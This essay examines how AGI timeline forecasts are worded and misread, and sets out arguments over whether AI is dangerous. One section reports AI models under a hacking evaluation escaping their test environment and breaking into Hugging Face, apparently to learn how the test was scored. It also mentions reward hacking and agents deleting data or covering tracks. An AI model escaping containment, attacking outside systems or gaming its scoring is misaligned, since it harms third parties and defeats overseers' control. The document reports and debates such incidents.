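The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires that the machine saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and an LLM trained on much of the public internet has very probably seen more. The question could therefore stay open because of a rule about training data, even though GPT-6 Astra has disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for over 90 years. Metaculus also used to call this question "artificial general intelligence", without "weakly", so anyone who quotes an old median from it as a date for AGI is quoting a forecast for what Metaculus now calls weakly general AI.

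Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. The median answer is 28 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first "general" AI. This order could appear even if hardly any forecasters believed it, because only 357 people answered the question about the interval, and adding two medians doesn't usually give the median of the total. It would also make sense for a superintelligence to arrive before a robot that could build the car required for "general" AI. But anyone who put the three figures in order without reading the criteria would conclude that AI will exceed human abilities before it equals them.

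The medians also move quickly. In late July 2026 they stood at August 2028 and October 2032, and over the next three months they moved earlier by about one year and two years, respectively. Longterm Wiki's summary, which compares the criteria with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gives mid-2030 for general AI. The current median is close to that, despite what models have learned to do since.

### Every task and every occupation

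AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers two questions that sound almost the same. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other is when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round and compares them with those from the previous round.

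| Year with a 50% chance | 2022 round | 2023 round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| Gap between the answers | 104 years | 69 years | |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, rather than what employers would adopt, so slow adoption can't explain why the date for occupations was later. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to make their answers consistent. Perhaps "every task" made people think of a list of separate puzzles, while "every occupation" made them think of surgeons and judges.

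One speaker can therefore cite the survey to say that AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047, and another can cite it to say that they don't expect full automation until the next century. The release of ChatGPT between rounds was a good reason to revise forecasts, but an estimate that moved by 48 years in about a year can't have been very firm.

### An 80 per cent chance and a median of 2050

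The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. The survey's panel, LEAP, includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They considered a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

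The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such a system will arrive before 2100. The median year was 2050, but this was conditional, meaning that the experts gave it on the assumption that AGI does arrive before 2100. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So "experts say 2050" misreports the survey, because these figures imply that AGI will probably not have arrived by then. The experts also gave a conditional chance of 25 per cent by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065, or about 20 and 60 per cent overall. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. It is also wrong to cite the survey as evidence that AGI is safely far away, because the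 overall chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent.

This calculation is only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose a panel has three members, who put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90, 80 and 30 per cent. If AGI arrives before then, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 20, 90 and 50 per cent. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But the members' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 18, 72 and 15 per cent, with a median of 18. The right figure comes from multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

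The panelists also estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than the chance that it will exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks the AI effect will stop most colleagues from admitting it until 2050, should answer 2050. The institute also describes AGI in a footnote as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which differs from beating the 90th percentile.

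*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question in which panelists predicted what share of the panel would say that an event had happened. That share isn't a probability. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, so she may sincerely predict that hardly any panelists will say it did. Reporting her answer as a probability of nearly zero would badly understate her view. The 2026 question avoids this problem because panelists answer it with a probability.

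### Forecasts that failed in both directions

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed by either date.

The failed forecasts showed only that the optimists had the date wrong, but they made denial look prudent. A sceptic who said "not this year" every year from 1965 to 2015 was right every time, while investors who believed the optimists lost money in the AI winters. Denial was also safer for a forecaster's reputation, because someone who gives a date can turn out to be wrong when it passes, and someone who says "never" can't. People who said every year until 1902 that nobody would fly an aeroplane that year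 were also right every time, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and amateurs gave similar dates, and over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. A date that near interests people, but few of them will check the prediction when the date comes.

More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the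 experts 24.6 per cent.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technology. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times too high. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Predicting no change is much like the sceptic's "not this year". It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

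The LEAP panel has made similar mistakes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that this was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of them between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked. The test is small, so the caution is reasonable, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

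In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

People who expect AGI soon have a better recent record on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 forecasts from the start of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on FrontierMath (40 per cent against an actual 40.7), too high on SWE-bench Verified (88 against 80.9) and too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62 against 82). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have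 a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

The comparison with the 2022 tournament isn't quite fair, because predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting three. Within Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Those with the most aggressive forecasts have also overestimated the speed of progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI starts to automate its own research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it predicted. At 80 per cent, something it expected to take two years would take two and a half.

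*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may be exaggerating, since they profit from excitement about AI, or the panel may be too cautious. The panel's record on benchmarks is some evidence that it is too cautious, but doing well on a benchmark requires much less than superintelligence.

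80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from several groups of experts and concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected, so a good record of predicting benchmark results is not a reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

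### From "not intelligent" to "not dangerous"

Landgrebe and Smith gave their book the subtitle *AI without fear*. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they dismiss as extreme exaggeration the idea that mankind is building the tools of its own destruction, with "evil, hyperintelligent" AI systems that will one day switch us off. Their reasoning seems to be:

1. AI could destroy mankind only if it had general intelligence.
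2. AGI is impossible.
3. So AI will not destroy mankind.

Most critics of the essay attack its second premise, but the first is at least as doubtful, and the essay gives no argument for it. The harm something does depends on what it can do. The smallpox virus understands nothing, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. A machine that could plan an attack on a power grid would be just as dangerous if Searle were right that it understood none of the words in the plan.

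Landgrebe and Smith themselves give an example of harm without intelligence. They say that code written by LLMs too often causes outages because the models can't take account of how a larger system fits together, and they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. If they are right, those outages happened because the models lacked intelligence.

People can also use an unintelligent machine to do harm. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rates a model's risk by what it enables someone to do, so the rating doesn't depend on whether the model is intelligent. A model is rated "high" for chemical, biological and nuclear risks if it gives anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. The forecasters in Epoch's survey gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI's models would reach this level in 2025, but the models did reach it. OpenAI assigned this rating itself, and it doesn't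 prove that a beginner could build a weapon with a chatbot.

OpenAI has also changed its criteria for judging risk. Epoch asked in a survey whether the risk from persuasion would also rise to "high", but OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so nobody could settle the question.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they are only denying that machines will turn on us and wipe us out. That would be a much more modest claim than "AI without fear", and they would still have to show that such a disaster requires general intelligence. A machine could wipe us out without being evil if it pursued some harmless goal by dangerous means and was hard to stop.

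Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss the view that intelligence has no single core and is just a jumble of rules of thumb. They answer that a machine that had mastered all our rules of thumb would clearly still be dangerous. This is a good reply if the machine can do what people do, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who says machines will never be able to.

The AI effect can lead people to dismiss danger even if they have no theory of intelligence. If they decide after every success that the task was mere computation, they will never see a success as a warning. This was harmless with chess, but if a machine breaks into a hospital's computers, the harm is the same whether or not anyone calls hacking a form of intelligence.

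### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

A few days after OpenAI disclosed this, Sam Altman announced that we were in the singularity. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter respond that the models had no goals except those people gave them. They add that the models learned nothing from the attack, because their weights, the numbers set by training, did not change. They see the incident as a gross failure of security governance, not a sign of emerging superintelligence. They object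 to saying that an agent "went rogue", because this blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineers.

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, considers the hack the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. She says people in the industry had long expected something like it and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent it. She points to "reward hacking", where an AI system finds an unintended way to meet its goal. In other cases, AI agents have deleted data they were supposed to leave alone or covered their tracks.

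These readings are mostly compatible. Weak containment matters only if a model can get through it, and OpenAI had both weak containment and models that could find the gap. The models were no smarter afterwards, which is a good answer to Altman, since the singularity requires machines that improve themselves. But this is little evidence about the danger, because a model that learns nothing from an attack can still take thousands of steps over several days, and can do it again. OpenAI did supply the goal of a high score, but the harm came from the plan to break into another company, which OpenAI didn't supply.

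The disagreement is over whether ordinary care would have been enough to prevent the escapes. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks it would. He notes that millions of programmers use LLM agents with few problems, and says that OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran the agents with weak containment. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a race. One reader replied that models from other companies, including Meta, had also escaped from their test environments. If so, OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though several companies could be careless at once. Continued escapes at companies that take serious precautions would be good evidence for Toner's view.

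Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, says we can still shut AI off if we want to, and that we don't mainly because of greed. That is probably true of AI in general, but someone first has to notice a reason to shut it off. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack of 11 to 13 July.

Riemer, Peter and Newport all deny that these systems are superintelligent or close to it, yet they all think the incident is worth worrying about. They recognize that a machine isn't safe just because it isn't really intelligent. But breaking into one company is nowhere near destroying mankind, so the incident doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion about extinction. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't rule that out.

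Another of Newport's readers went further and used the Gödel argument to claim that superintelligence is impossible. This reader defined a superintelligent machine as one that makes no mistakes and surpasses people at everything, including deciding whether any logical statement is true. No such machine can exist, but worries about superintelligence don't depend on infallibility, because a machine that made far fewer mistakes than the best people would be enough to worry about.

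### From "possible" to "soon"

People who believe AI is possible in principle sometimes wrongly conclude that it will arrive soon. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Similarly, the brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but it doesn't help predict when a machine will be.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come close to this mistake. They discuss a sceptic's argument that today's systems improve mostly by training on more data, which doesn't seem like a way to build a machine that improves itself. They answer that new possibilities could "immediately create a self-improving system". Perhaps they could, but one could say that about almost any invention.

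A better argument for safety research doesn't require AGI to be near. If the research could take decades, a serious chance of dangerous machines within decades is a reason to start now. LEAP's figures imply a roughly 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, which would be enough for most people, although they would also need some reason to think that AGI would be dangerous. Sceptics have compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that we are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so the situation is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe.

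Forecasts of that danger also depend on wording. Three-quarters of the people in Epoch's survey put the chance that machines able to do every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10 per cent. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 per cent. The two groups may really disagree, but "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the Metaculus question covers only five years. Metaculus also rewards accurate forecasts with points, so forecasters have no points to gain from correctly predicting extinction.

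A label like "optimist" can be a poor guide to how much risk a researcher sees in AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

### Present harms

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence is harmful whether or not superintelligence is possible, because it distracts people from damage that AI is doing now. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Schmidt was clearly using a promised benefit of AGI to excuse a present harm. But someone who warns that AGI could kill everyone isn't telling people to worry less about AI companies.

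AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the warnings. It argues that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable put it ahead of questions such as democratic governance, and that this affects what gets funded. Its example is the $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has put into AI safety research focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. That sum is small next to the industry, at about 1 per cent of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. But answering the complaint would require knowing what the donors would otherwise have funded.

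In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether discussion of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators and grant-makers may behave differently because they have limited time and money.

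Newport, by contrast, thinks the companies do harm now because they believe in superintelligence. In his view, people convinced that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he sees the attack on Hugging Face as a result of this attitude. He therefore wants governments to intervene, although he calls superintelligence a fairy tale.

Toner, who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, also wants intervention, but the two measures she suggests don't depend on whether AGI is possible. She proposes that companies regularly test the best models they use internally, perhaps every three months, not just those they are about to release. She also suggests borrowing accident-reporting rules from other industries, because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack voluntarily and no existing policy on advanced AI would have required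 them to.
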